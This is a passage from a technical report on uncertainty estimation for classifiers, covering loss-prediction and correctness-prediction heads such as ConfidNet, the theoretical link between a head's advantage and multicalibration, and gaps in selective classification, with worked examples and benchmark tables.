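| ImageNet-21k (used in training) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CUB 200 (birds) | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| CARS 196 | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.495 | 0.524 |

The loss head did better than the classifier's own entropy on seven of the twelve unseen datasets and worse on five, with averages of 0.652 and 0.648. The entropy can therefore do most of what the head can. The head's advantage is practical, since computing the entropy requires a final layer with 17 million parameters, which a network trained for another purpose may not have. Larger heads, artificially degraded training images and a softer version of the pairwise target did not significantly improve the results. In the ImageNet benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods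 likewise detected errors about as well as an ordinary classifier.

A score with an R-AUROC of 0.74 can still be useful. In a search system that returns the nearest neighbour of a pet photograph, 22.8% of the results showed the wrong breed. Refusing the most uncertain 10% of queries reduced this to 19.6%, and also removing the most uncertain 10% of images from the database reduced it to 16.3%.

### Aleatoric rather than epistemic

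Kirchhof and colleagues concluded that their head measures aleatoric uncertainty and hardly any epistemic uncertainty. It gave higher scores to ImageNet photographs that human annotators had assigned several labels or none, and detected them with an AUROC of 0.70. Blurring, covering, noise and extreme zoom all raised the scores. The scores separated pretraining images from images in the unseen datasets with an AUROC of only 0.503, about chance level.

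The rise under blur does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because a blurred photograph is both harder to make out and less like the training images. The dataset comparison is better evidence, though birds, cars and products may not be very different from the 21,000 classes the network was trained on.

The head probably lacks an epistemic signal because of its training data. Expected loss contains both kinds of uncertainty (0.61 and 0.15 in the earlier example), but this head learned from losses on the same collection that had trained the classifier, where few inputs were unfamiliar and ambiguity was a major reason for a high loss. Lahlou and colleagues left out whole classes to include errors on unfamiliar inputs. The missing signal is convenient when a pretrained head is applied to a new dataset, since every image might otherwise get a high score, but it is a serious defect for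 detecting foreign inputs.

### A predicted loss is not a chance of error

A user who sees a predicted loss of 0.70 can't tell how often the classifier is wrong on such inputs. If a two-class classifier gives both classes a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time, its expected loss is 0.693. If it gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 and is right 85% of the time, its expected loss is 0.699, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6. A perfect loss head would rank the second input as slightly more uncertain, although the classifier is wrong 15% of the time on inputs like the second and 50% of the time on inputs like the first.

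With more than two classes, the problem remains even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Its expected loss then equals the entropy of its output, and two outputs with the same MSP, and therefore the same chance of error, can have different entropies. Replacing the loss with 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one avoids the problem and turns the method into correctness prediction.

A head trained on pairs produces scores with no fixed unit. The URL benchmark allows this for pretrained heads, because nobody can calibrate a score before knowing the number of classes or the loss in the new task. A user with labelled data from that task can then convert the scores into probabilities.

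### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Satellite and aerial images are a harder test of transfer. In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the 2024 design to satellite images of Europe at 10 metres per pixel and aerial images of France at 20 centimetres per pixel. Their heads transferred to new places and new tasks, such as identifying tree species in Chile. When they discarded the images with the highest scores, a separately trained classifier had a lower average loss on the rest.

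Heads trained on ImageNet gave unreliable scores on the same images. The features transferred about equally well in both cases, so Kondylatos and colleagues attribute the failure to the head alone. Good pretrained features therefore don't guarantee that the loss head attached to them will work. Heads trained on overhead images worked best when the new images had a similar resolution to the training images.

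Some recent systems use loss prediction to decide how much to rely on each source of information. *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) combines two types of input and gives each an uncertainty score. Training compares the examples in a batch and encourages higher confidence on those with lower losses, much as Yoo and Kweon did with pairs. The scores determine how much each type of input contributes to the prediction.

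*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies loss prediction to robots that choose actions with the help of retrieved demonstrations. The developers freeze the robot's policy and train a head to predict the error in the policy's actions. They train the head on the same demonstrations they used to adapt the policy, so the policy's errors on them are probably small. To show the head more failures, they replace some retrieved demonstrations with misleading ones from another task or from the wrong stage of the right task.

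## Correctness prediction

Correctness prediction trains a head to predict whether the classifier's chosen class is correct, which is a simpler target than the loss. The head outputs an estimated probability, so for any input, a score of 0.7 means an estimated 70% chance that the class is correct.

### What the head learns

The head computes a raw score s(x) from the features of an input x, and a sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

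h(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x)))

Let c be 1 if the classifier's prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy,

−c · log h(x) − (1 − c) · log(1 − h(x)),

and the uncertainty score is 1 − h(x).

In the earlier example of images whose label is class 1 with probability 0.7, a classifier that always predicts class 1 has an average cross-entropy of −0.7 log h − 0.3 log(1 − h), which is lowest at h = 0.7. The uncertainty is then 0.3, the average of a loss that is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Correctness prediction is therefore loss prediction with this 0-or-1 loss as the target, and Mucsányi and colleagues classify it that way. The average squared error between h(x) and c would also be lowest at h = 0.7, and *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, 2023) shows the equivalent result for class probabilities.

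Predicting correctness instead of loss solves the ranking problem that a predicted cross-entropy can have. The two inputs in the earlier example have almost the same expected loss, but an ideal correctness head would output 0.50 for one and 0.85 for the other, which are their probabilities of being classified correctly.

The correctness label c is less detailed than the loss. Suppose the classifier misclassifies two images, giving the true class a probability of 0.48 for the first and 0.001 for the second. The cross-entropy losses are 0.73 and 6.9, but c is 0 for both. Likewise, c is 1 for a correct prediction whether its probability is 0.40 or 0.9999.

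### ConfidNet and the true-class probability

ConfidNet, the best-known method of this kind, keeps some of that detail. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a head to predict the true class probability (TCP), their term for the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Learned confidence scores already existed. Blatz and colleagues had trained a model to separate correct from erroneous machine translations in 2004, and a NeurIPS reviewer (2019) considered only the TCP target new.

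For a correct prediction, TCP equals MSP. For a wrong one, TCP is at most 1 − MSP, because the predicted class has the rest of the probability, so a more confident mistake has a lower maximum TCP. In the example of ten predictions at the start of this report, the seven correct ones have TCPs of at least 0.60, while the three wrong ones, with confidences of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.55, have TCPs of at most 0.08, 0.30 and 0.45. TCP therefore ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, for an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.76 for MSP.

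Corbière and colleagues prove that a prediction must be correct if the true class probability (TCP) is above 1/2, since no other class can have as much. With K classes, a prediction must be wrong if its TCP is below 1/K, because the probabilities average 1/K and some other class must therefore have more than that. Between these bounds, the TCPs of correct and wrong predictions can overlap. For example, a correct prediction with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has a TCP of 0.40, which is lower than that of a wrong prediction that gives the true class 0.45 and another class 0.55. They found very little overlap on CIFAR-10.

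This separation is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because computing TCP requires the true label, which alone would separate right from wrong predictions perfectly. The method's usefulness depends on how well a head can predict TCP from the features.

TCP equals exp(−loss), where the loss is the cross-entropy, so ConfidNet can also be seen as predicting the loss on a scale from 0 to 1. This scale compresses large losses, which limits the influence of gross errors. TCPs of 0.01 and 0.0001 are nearly equal, but the corresponding losses are 4.6 and 9.2.

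Training has two stages. In the first, the classifier stays frozen while a head of five dense layers learns to predict TCP from the features that feed the classifier's final layer, using a squared-error loss. The second stage fine-tunes a copy of the layers that compute those features, together with the head, with dropout off and a lower learning rate. The original classifier keeps its own layers, so its predictions do not change.

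*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, reports averages over five runs. Its main metric is the area under the precision–recall curve for errors (AUPR). If someone checks the least confident predictions first, precision is the share of checked predictions that are wrong, recall is the share of all errors found, and AUPR is the average precision over all levels of recall. Checking in random order gives an AUPR roughly equal to the error rate.

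| Dataset and network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR, MSP | AUPR, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.473 | 0.597 |
| MNIST digits, small convolutional | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.361 | 0.455 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.462 | 0.486 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.713 | 0.736 |

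ConfidNet did better than MSP in every row, but the gains in AUROC were small, from 0.002 to 0.013. The large gains in AUPR were on MNIST, where the classifiers made few mistakes. The networks were also small by later standards, and the CIFAR-100 classifier was right on only about 66% of unseen images.

### Later tests of ConfidNet

Jaeger and colleagues confirmed part of the original result in their 2022 benchmark, where ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But averaging over dropout samples also made the classifier more accurate, and dropout did better on both datasets when measured by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which reflects both accuracy and how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions.

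On ordinary test data, ConfidNet was slightly better than plain MSP on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. It reduced the risk–coverage area from 0.010 to 0.005 on tissue slides, though results on that dataset varied a lot between runs. On wildlife camera photographs, it increased the area from 0.062 to 0.143. A few confident mistakes can change this metric a lot, so the last gap may overstate how much worse ConfidNet is on those photographs.

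In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) avoided both difficulties by comparing AUROC on the same classifiers. They tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and no score, including ConfidNet, consistently beat the softmax baseline. They set up ConfidNet from the published code but did not tune the main model further, so they seem to have left out the second stage. If so, they tested a weaker version of ConfidNet than the one in the table.

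Numerical precision can also distort comparisons with MSP. The softmax rounds probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, so the inputs that receive them can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.949 for MSP with 64-bit numbers and 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers. A trained head could therefore appear to beat MSP by 0.09 without adding any information. The effect was negligible for convolutional networks, so it probably does not explain ConfidNet's original gains.

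### The shortage of errors

A correctness head has to learn to recognize errors, but a well-trained classifier provides few examples. One with 99.9% accuracy on 50,000 training images makes only 50 errors on them. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so even a linear head has about ten times as many parameters as there are training errors. Those errors may also be unrepresentative, since an image still misclassified after long training may be mislabeled. Held-out images provide more errors, with 500 in 10,000 images if accuracy is 95%.

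Training the head on the classifier's own training images would also make its average output too high. When a head with a free offset minimizes binary cross-entropy, its average output equals the classifier's accuracy on the data used to train the head. On the classifier's training images, that average would be 0.999, although the classifier is right on only 95% of new images.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* warns that ConfidNet and similar methods may fail when training accuracy is high. Training the head to predict the true-class probability (TCP), rather than whether the prediction is right or wrong, helps somewhat because it distinguishes a right prediction at 0.6 from one at 0.999. On CIFAR-10, the TCP target gave an AUPR of 0.499, compared with 0.480 for binary cross-entropy on right and wrong. On SVHN the values were 0.507 and 0.500, a gap smaller than the usual variation between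 runs. But TCP adds little detail if the network gives nearly every training image a true-class probability of 0.999.

Dividing TCP by MSP gives another target, which is 1 for every correct prediction and below 1 for every wrong one. This target did worse than TCP on CIFAR-10 but better (0.514 against 0.505) on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. Corbière and colleagues relate this to the number of errors, which is much larger when each pixel counts as an example.

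Holding out data can leave a correctness predictor with fewer errors to learn from. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead of the training set, AUPR fell from 0.597 to 0.382 for the simpler MNIST network. Training and held-out accuracy were both above 97%, so the held-out tenth contained far fewer errors than the rest. A held-out tenth contains more errors only if its error rate is over nine times the training error rate. On CIFAR-100, the held-out error rate was 34% and the training error rate was 4.4%, or about 1,700 and 2,000 errors, and AUPR was practically the same (0.738 and 0.736). In the example with 99.9% training accuracy, the held-out error rate is 50 times the training error rate, so holding out data makes much more sense.

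The table compares the remedies for a classifier with 50,000 labelled images, assuming that accuracy on unseen images stays at 95%.

| Remedy | Errors available | Images taken from the classifier | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | 500 | 10,000 | The classifier may become less accurate |
| Five copies, each tested on the fifth it did not see | 2,500 | None | Five extra training runs |
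| Augmentation | As many as needed | None | Artificial errors may differ from natural ones |
| Greater weight on errors | 50 | None | Distorted probabilities |
| Separate network for confidence | 50 | None | A second network to run, and more parameters to fit |

Lahlou and colleagues also used such copies for loss prediction. The copies make the best use of the labels, but their errors only resemble those of the final classifier.

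Augmentation means altering training images until the classifier fails on some of them. Corbière and colleagues say the number of available errors limits ConfidNet, and they propose aggressive augmentation as future work. However, the head may learn to recognise the alteration. If all the artificial errors come from blurred images, it can do well in training by detecting blur, which won't help with a sharp photograph of an unusual dog.

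Weighting makes each error count w times in the training objective. For inputs on which the classifier is right with probability p, the best output is p / (p + w(1 − p)) instead of p. With p = 0.95 and w = 19, it is 0.5. In the ideal case the inputs keep the same order, and inverting the formula recovers p. Weighting may make training easier, but it adds no information about errors. Focal loss, a related technique that concentrates training on hard examples, did no better than ordinary binary cross-entropy in tests by Corbière and colleagues.

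A separate network doesn't add errors either. It provides the head with features that the classifier wasn't trained to keep, which is the purpose of the fine-tuned copy in ConfidNet's second stage.

### Joint or separate training

A head trained jointly with the classifier has many errors to learn from, because the classifier gets most images wrong early in training. But the network changes after making these errors, and by the time it converges, most of its training errors are gone. Joint training also causes the same gradient conflict as with loss heads.

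Training the head afterwards on frozen features avoids both problems, since the target no longer changes and the classifier cannot get worse. It also lets the developer choose which data to train the head on. However, the head can use only the information in the classifier's features.

ConfidNet's results suggest that this restriction matters. On CIFAR-100 in the 2020 experiments, the head on frozen features had an AUPR of 0.713, the same as MSP, and fine-tuning the copy raised it to 0.736. Corbière and colleagues describe the frozen head as a significant improvement over the baselines, which fits their MNIST result (0.445 against 0.361) but not the CIFAR-100 result. Using the fine-tuned copy roughly doubles the computation per input, though they report that ConfidNet still detects errors better than an ensemble of two networks.

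A reasonable default is to freeze the classifier, train a small head on held-out data, and add a fine-tuned copy only if it clearly improves the ranking on further data.

### Is the output calibrated?

Expected binary cross-entropy is lowest when the head outputs the true probability that the classifier's prediction is correct, so a head trained on enough held-out data should be close to calibrated if there is no distribution shift. This does not apply to a head trained with extra weight on errors, or to one trained on the classifier's own training images, which learns the classifier's accuracy on those images instead of on new ones.

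ConfidNet's output isn't a probability of being right even in theory. With a squared error it converges to the average TCP, which for a two-class classifier with accuracy a and confidence m on a group of similar inputs is

a · m + (1 − a)(1 − m).

The expected true class probability (TCP) is 0.58 for inputs with an accuracy of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.6, and 0.68 for inputs with an accuracy of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.95. A perfect ConfidNet would therefore rank the less accurate group higher, while a perfect head trained to predict whether the classifier is correct would output 0.9 and 0.7. The TCP target makes learning easier when errors are scarce, but it passes some of the classifier's miscalibration into the score.

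If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the average TCP is Σ p_k², because class k is the true one with probability p_k and TCP then equals p_k. Computing this sum requires no training, and DOCTOR, one of the scores Bernhardt and colleagues tested, uses it directly.

Platt scaling can recalibrate either kind of head. It replaces the raw score s(x) with a · s(x) + b before the sigmoid and fits a and b on held-out data. Because it fits only two numbers, it needs far fewer examples of classifier errors than training the head. If a is positive, the ranking of inputs by score stays the same.

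### Work in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work uses MSP instead of a correctness head. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still cites MSP as the best score across a wide range of datasets.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied classifiers that recognise actions from several kinds of input, such as video and optical flow (the motion between frames). They found that when the combined prediction is wrong, its confidence is more often below that of a prediction from one input alone. Their training adds a penalty for such drops:

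½ · [max(0, conf₁ − conf) + max(0, conf₂ − conf)]

With confidences of 0.8 from video, 0.6 from optical flow and 0.5 from the combination, the penalty is 0.2. Training with this penalty removes a useful warning sign, but according to the paper, it also teaches the network to lower the confidence of an unreliable single input.

One approach makes up for the shortage of errors by creating artificial failures. It swaps 32 to 256 features between two inputs and moves the label proportionally towards an extra "outlier" class, so that swapping 128 features moves it halfway. This doesn't require holding back any of the classifier's training data, but it changes the classifier and therefore its mistakes. The full method improved AUROC by up to 1.63% over the best earlier method.

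*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), by contrast, leaves the image classifier unchanged. Its analysis found that most of the information about class separation in feature-space distances is redundant once MSP is included, because the final layer has already used it. The proposed score therefore measures distance to nearby examples of each class using only the part of the features outside their main directions of variation, and adds the result to MSP with a single weight tuned on validation data. Tuning one weight requires far fewer misclassified examples than training a head.

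## When a trained head can beat the classifier's own confidence

Several of the trained heads described so far did little better than scores that need no training, such as MSP or entropy. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. They prove that a loss head can do much better than the classifier's own probabilities only if those probabilities are wrong, on average, for some group of inputs that the head can pick out.

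### Self-entropy and advantage

Their theory covers two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a classifier that outputs a probability p for class 1. The easiest loss to work with is the squared loss, (y − p)², where y is the label. If p is the true probability, the loss is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages to

self-entropy = p(1 − p).

For cross-entropy, the same calculation gives the ordinary entropy of the output. Self-entropy needs no training, so a loss head is worth adding only if it predicts the loss more accurately. The head's advantage measures how much more accurately it does so, with E standing for the average over inputs and labels:

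advantage = E[(loss − self-entropy)²] − E[(loss − head)²]

Suppose a classifier outputs 0.8 for every input, but the inputs come from two equally large groups.

| | Group A | Group B | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| True share of class 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Self-entropy | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Actual average loss | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The classifier is calibrated on average, and its self-entropy equals its average loss, but within each group the self-entropy is off by 0.06. A head that can distinguish the groups outputs 0.10 for A and 0.22 for B, which gives it an advantage of 0.06², or 0.0036.

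That looks small beside the self-entropy's squared error of 0.0576, because most of that error comes from label noise that no head can predict. The effect on ranking is much larger. The classifier's confidence is the same for every input, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5 and its accuracy at half coverage is 0.80. Ranking group A above group B raises the AUROC to 0.66 and the accuracy at half coverage to 0.90.

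Temperature scaling doesn't help here. The logits are the same for every input, so changing the temperature only replaces 0.8 with another constant, and 0.8 is already the best constant.

Correcting the classifier within each group removes the head's advantage. If the classifier outputs 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, its self-entropy is 0.09 on A and 0.21 on B, equal to its new average loss on each group. MSP then ranks the inputs as the head did, and the overall average loss falls from 0.16 to 0.15.

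### Three levels of information

Whether a head can find the two groups depends on what it reads. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- A prediction-only head reads the classifier's output p and nothing else. Self-entropy is itself a predictor of this kind.
- An input-aware head also reads the input.
- A representation-aware head reads p, the input and some further description of it. The description is internal if the classifier computes it on the way to its prediction, as with the features of a hidden layer. It is external if it comes from elsewhere, such as another network or a human expert.

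In the example, a prediction-only head sees 0.8 every time and can't gain anything. An input-aware head gains if the input reveals the group.

A classifier's internal features are useful to a trained head because the head is usually much smaller than the classifier. A head with two layers can't compute features that took the classifier fifty layers, although a powerful enough head could compute them from the input. An external description can add facts that aren't in the input.

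### How advantage and multicalibration bound each other

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in 2018 as a standard of fairness between groups. Its formal version uses a collection C of test functions c, each of which gives every input a weight between −1 and 1:

multicalibration error = the largest value of |E[(y − p) · c]| over all c in C

A weight of 1 everywhere tests only the overall average and gives an error of zero in the two-group example, while a weight of 1 on group A and −1 on group B gives 0.1. The test functions may use the same three levels of information as the heads, so a head with more information corresponds to a stricter kind of calibration.

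For losses between 0 and 1, the central theorem says that

½ · (largest advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage).

The left side uses the largest advantage of any head in a chosen set, and the theorem builds the test functions from the heads in that set. On the right side, the set also includes mixtures of each head with the self-entropy.

Both halves of the proof rest on one identity. Let s(p) be the loss when the label is 1 minus the loss when it is 0, which for squared loss is 1 − 2p. Then

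loss − self-entropy = (y − p) · s(p).

At p = 0.8, s is −0.6. A label of 1 gives a loss of 0.04, which is 0.12 below the self-entropy of 0.16. The error in the self-entropy is therefore the calibration error y − p multiplied by s, which here is 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12.

To get from a good head to a calibration fault, let d be the head's output minus the self-entropy. Expanding the squares in the definition of advantage gives

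advantage = 2 · E[d · s(p) · (y − p)] − E[d²].

Dropping the last term can only make the right side larger, so E[d · s(p) · (y − p)] is at least half the advantage. The product d · s(p) is therefore a test function that detects the fault. It picks out the inputs where the head and the classifier disagree most about the loss.

Conversely, suppose there is a function d, with values between −1 and 1, for which E[d · s(p) · (y − p)] equals some positive number β. Adding βd to the self-entropy gives a new loss predictor whose squared error is lower by 2β² − β² · E[d²], which is at least β². In the example, d can be −1 on group A and 1 on group B. Then β is 0.06, and the new predictor outputs 0.10 and 0.22, the same values as the ideal head.

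The theorem makes loss prediction a practical test for hidden miscalibration, since anyone with a regression library can train a head and measure its advantage. In the two-group example, about 240 labelled test inputs would make the measured advantage twice its standard error. Training a head to find the groups would usually take many more labelled inputs.

A fault found this way also shows how to repair the classifier. Gollakota and colleagues adapt an algorithm that searches for a violated test, shifts p slightly in the direction the test indicates and repeats. It needs at most 4/α² rounds to bring the multicalibration error below α, or 1,600 rounds for α = 0.05. With a suitable collection of tests, the repaired classifier's self-entropy predicts the loss nearly as well as the best available loss head for every loss in a family, so users who care about different losses don't each need to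 train a head.

The results also extend to losses that don't reward accurate probabilities, as long as no blanket substitution, such as answering "dog" whenever the classifier answers "cat", would lower the average loss. The theory therefore covers correctness prediction, whose loss is 0 or 1.

### The blind spot at one half

A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25 whatever the label is. Its self-entropy is also 0.25, so no head can predict the loss better, even if 90% of the inputs belong to class 1 and the classifier is badly miscalibrated. In the identity above, s(0.5) is zero, which cancels the calibration error.

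The effect fades gradually on either side of one half. If the classifier in the two-group example output 0.55 for everyone, and the true rates were 0.65 and 0.45, its calibration errors would be as large as before. But s would be only −0.1, and the head's advantage would fall from 0.0036 to 0.0001. So if a classifier often outputs probabilities near one half, the head's lack of advantage is only weak evidence that the classifier is well calibrated.

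Cross-entropy has the same blind spot. Other losses have blind spots elsewhere, and Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing with several losses whose blind spots differ. A correctness head avoids most of the problem because its target differs by 1 between right and wrong predictions at every level of confidence.

### Heads that read the classifier's features

Most loss and correctness heads read the classifier's own last hidden layer. For such a head, the theorem implies that either the head has little advantage over the self-entropy or the classifier's final layer is making poor use of the same features. In the second case, the developer could use the head's output to improve the classifier's predictions. Gollakota and colleagues compare the ideal outcome to the end of successful training in a generative adversarial network, when the network trained to tell generated images from real ones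 can no longer do so.

Ordinary training already removes some of the errors a head could exploit. If the final layer minimises cross-entropy without regularisation, its calibration errors on the training data average to zero when weighted by any single feature. A head can still exploit combinations of features, or errors that appear only on new data, which is another reason to train it on held-out examples.

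Heads can be useful despite the theorem. Training a head together with the classifier may improve the classifier. Some networks also have no self-entropy to compare with the head's output. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, has a head that predicts how well each outline overlaps the true one, which its main output does not directly supply. A head is also useful when someone else owns the classifier and won't change it.

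A head is most clearly useful when it has information the classifier lacks. Suppose a hospital buys a classifier for X-rays, and groups A and B differ in the patients' medical history but look the same on the X-ray. The best possible output from the X-ray alone is 0.8, and no head that uses only the X-ray can do better. A head that also uses the history gains the full 0.0036. The hospital could equally use the history to correct the diagnosis, so even here the head's advantage shows that the classifier could be improved.

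Features from a large pretrained network are a less certain source of extra information. If the network is given the same X-ray as the classifier, its features can't add facts about the patient. But they may capture something in the image that the classifier missed, because the network was trained on millions of other images.

### Experiments on tables of data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two public datasets, one on credit card defaults and one on a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six kinds of classifier, from naive Bayes to a neural network with three hidden layers. For each classifier, they trained four kinds of loss predictor that read both the input and the classifier's output. They measured calibration error within 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, defined by attributes such as occupation, education and gender, and took the worst subgroup's error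 as the multicalibration error.

Every kind of loss predictor had a larger advantage when the classifier had a higher multicalibration error. For the poorly calibrated classifiers (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees), the advantage was also larger in subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and the neural network, it was negligible in every subgroup.

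These results support the theorem but are weak evidence about deep image classifiers. None of the heads took a hidden layer as input, so the experiments did not test the setup most deep learning methods use. Both tasks had two classes and a modest number of columns, and the subgroups were known in advance. Only one of the six classifiers was a neural network, and it was among those that loss prediction did not help. A deep image network can be much more overconfident than this one, and a head may then beat the network's own confidence just by correcting its average.

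Such a gain has no effect on ranking. The two-class network from the discussion of temperature scaling has a confidence of 0.98 on every input and an accuracy of 0.90. A head that always outputs an error probability of 0.10 has an advantage of (0.10 − 0.02)², or 0.0064, for the 0-or-1 loss. This is nearly twice the advantage of the two-group head for squared loss, but the head gives every input the same score and so cannot rank them. A fair test therefore requires fitting a temperature first, then checking whether the head still has an advantage.

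### The gap to perfect selection

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot study selective classification by comparing a classifier with an oracle that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. For a classifier of accuracy a, the oracle's accuracy is 1 up to coverage a and a/c at any higher coverage c. The selective-classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's at the same coverage. They bound this gap by a sum of five terms.

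| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation | Additional errors because this classifier is not the best possible one | Larger or pretrained networks |
| Ranking | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | A more informative confidence score |
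| Statistical error | Chance variation in a test on n inputs, which shrinks as 1/√n | More validation data |
| Optimisation and shift | Imperfect training, and differences between training and test data | Better training, adaptation to the new data |

At coverage c, the ranking term is the classifier's accuracy on the share c of inputs it is most likely to get right, minus its accuracy on the inputs actually accepted. At half coverage, the two-group classifier has an accuracy of 0.80, an ideal head has 0.90 and the oracle has 1.00. The ranking term accounts for 0.10 of the 0.20 gap between the classifier and the oracle. The other 0.10 would remain under any confidence score, because one in ten members of group A has the less likely label and these members can't be identified from the input.

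The five terms add up to an upper bound on the gap, not to the gap itself. In this example, the accepted inputs come equally from both groups, so their Bayes noise is 0.20. Adding the ranking term gives 0.30, although the gap is only 0.20, because the noise in group B counts twice, once as noise and once as a ranking mistake. For a fixed classifier, the ranking term is the useful part of the analysis because it is the only part of the true gap that a better score can remove.

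Rabanser and Papernot also connect this term to loss prediction, stating that the ranking term is at most √(2 · advantage) at every coverage c, where the advantage is that of the best head for the 0-or-1 loss. This fails at low coverage because the proof drops a factor of 1/c. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.8 for every input and is right on 80% of inputs overall, but is always right on a recognisable 1%. The best head's advantage is 0.0004, so the bound is 0.028. But at 1% coverage the head's accuracy is 1.00 and the classifier's is 0.80, a difference of 0.20. The bound √(2 · advantage / c) holds if the advantage is that of the best possible head, and it gives 0.28 here. A small advantage is therefore reassuring for a system that answers most inputs, but much less so for one that answers only the safest few.

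### Why rescaling leaves the ranking term almost unchanged

If a calibration method replaces each confidence with an increasing function of itself, the classifier accepts the same inputs as before at every coverage, so the ranking term doesn't change. Temperature scaling is an exception when there are more than two classes, because it can reverse the order of two inputs ranked by MSP. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures.

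This argument is weaker than it looks, because two inputs that tie at one temperature keep their new order beyond it unless they cross again. The effect on the ranking depends on how many pairs cross between T = 1 and the fitted temperature, which has to be measured experimentally. A better theoretical reason to expect little from temperature scaling is that a single number shared by all inputs can't add information about any particular input.

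Reordering the inputs doesn't necessarily rank them better, either. An earlier version of the study, in Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), recommended some forms of binning and class-by-class scaling of the logits because they can reorder inputs. The later paper advises against both. Histogram binning gives many inputs the same score, so the choice between them becomes random. The paper also cites tests by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both kinds of method consistently lowered AUROC.

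Rabanser and Papernot compared MSP, temperature-scaled MSP, self-adaptive training and an ensemble of five networks on three image datasets. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain examples during training and adds an extra class for abstaining. The thesis gives these values for Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models. The gap is the area between the oracle's curve and the real one.

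| Network | Measure | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Gap | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.159 |
| Small convolutional | ECE | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

The thesis gives the self-adaptive gaps for the two larger networks as 0.26 and 0.23. These are almost certainly misprints for 0.026 and 0.023, because the accompanying text calls the improvements slight.

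Temperature scaling cut the small network's ECE by more than three quarters but did not change its gap. The ensemble matched that ECE and also reduced the gap, by 10% for the small network and by about a quarter for the other two. However, self-adaptive training and ensembles also change the predictions, and the gap depends on accuracy as well as ranking. A random order has a gap of −a · log a, where a is the accuracy, and this shrinks as accuracy rises above about 37%. Part of the ensemble's gain may therefore come from higher accuracy rather than better ranking.

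The same dependence changes how to interpret another of their results. They ran two sizes of Gemma 3, a language model that Google released in 2025, on multiple-choice questions. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, accuracy rose from 56.2% with the smaller model to 68.9% with the larger one, and the gap fell from 0.114 to 0.091. Each gap is 35% of what a random order would give at the same accuracy. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, that percentage was 35% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one. The larger model answered more questions correctly, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

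### Trained heads as a test of the ranking

None of the approaches in the table is a trained head on a fixed classifier. Rabanser and Papernot recommend ConfidNet and similar heads for reducing the ranking term, but their evidence on heads comes from a separate experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images. After each epoch, they fitted a small network on the remaining 20% to predict the ResNet's errors from its 512 features. They measured how much better this head predicted errors on test images than the classifier's own estimate, 1 − MSP.

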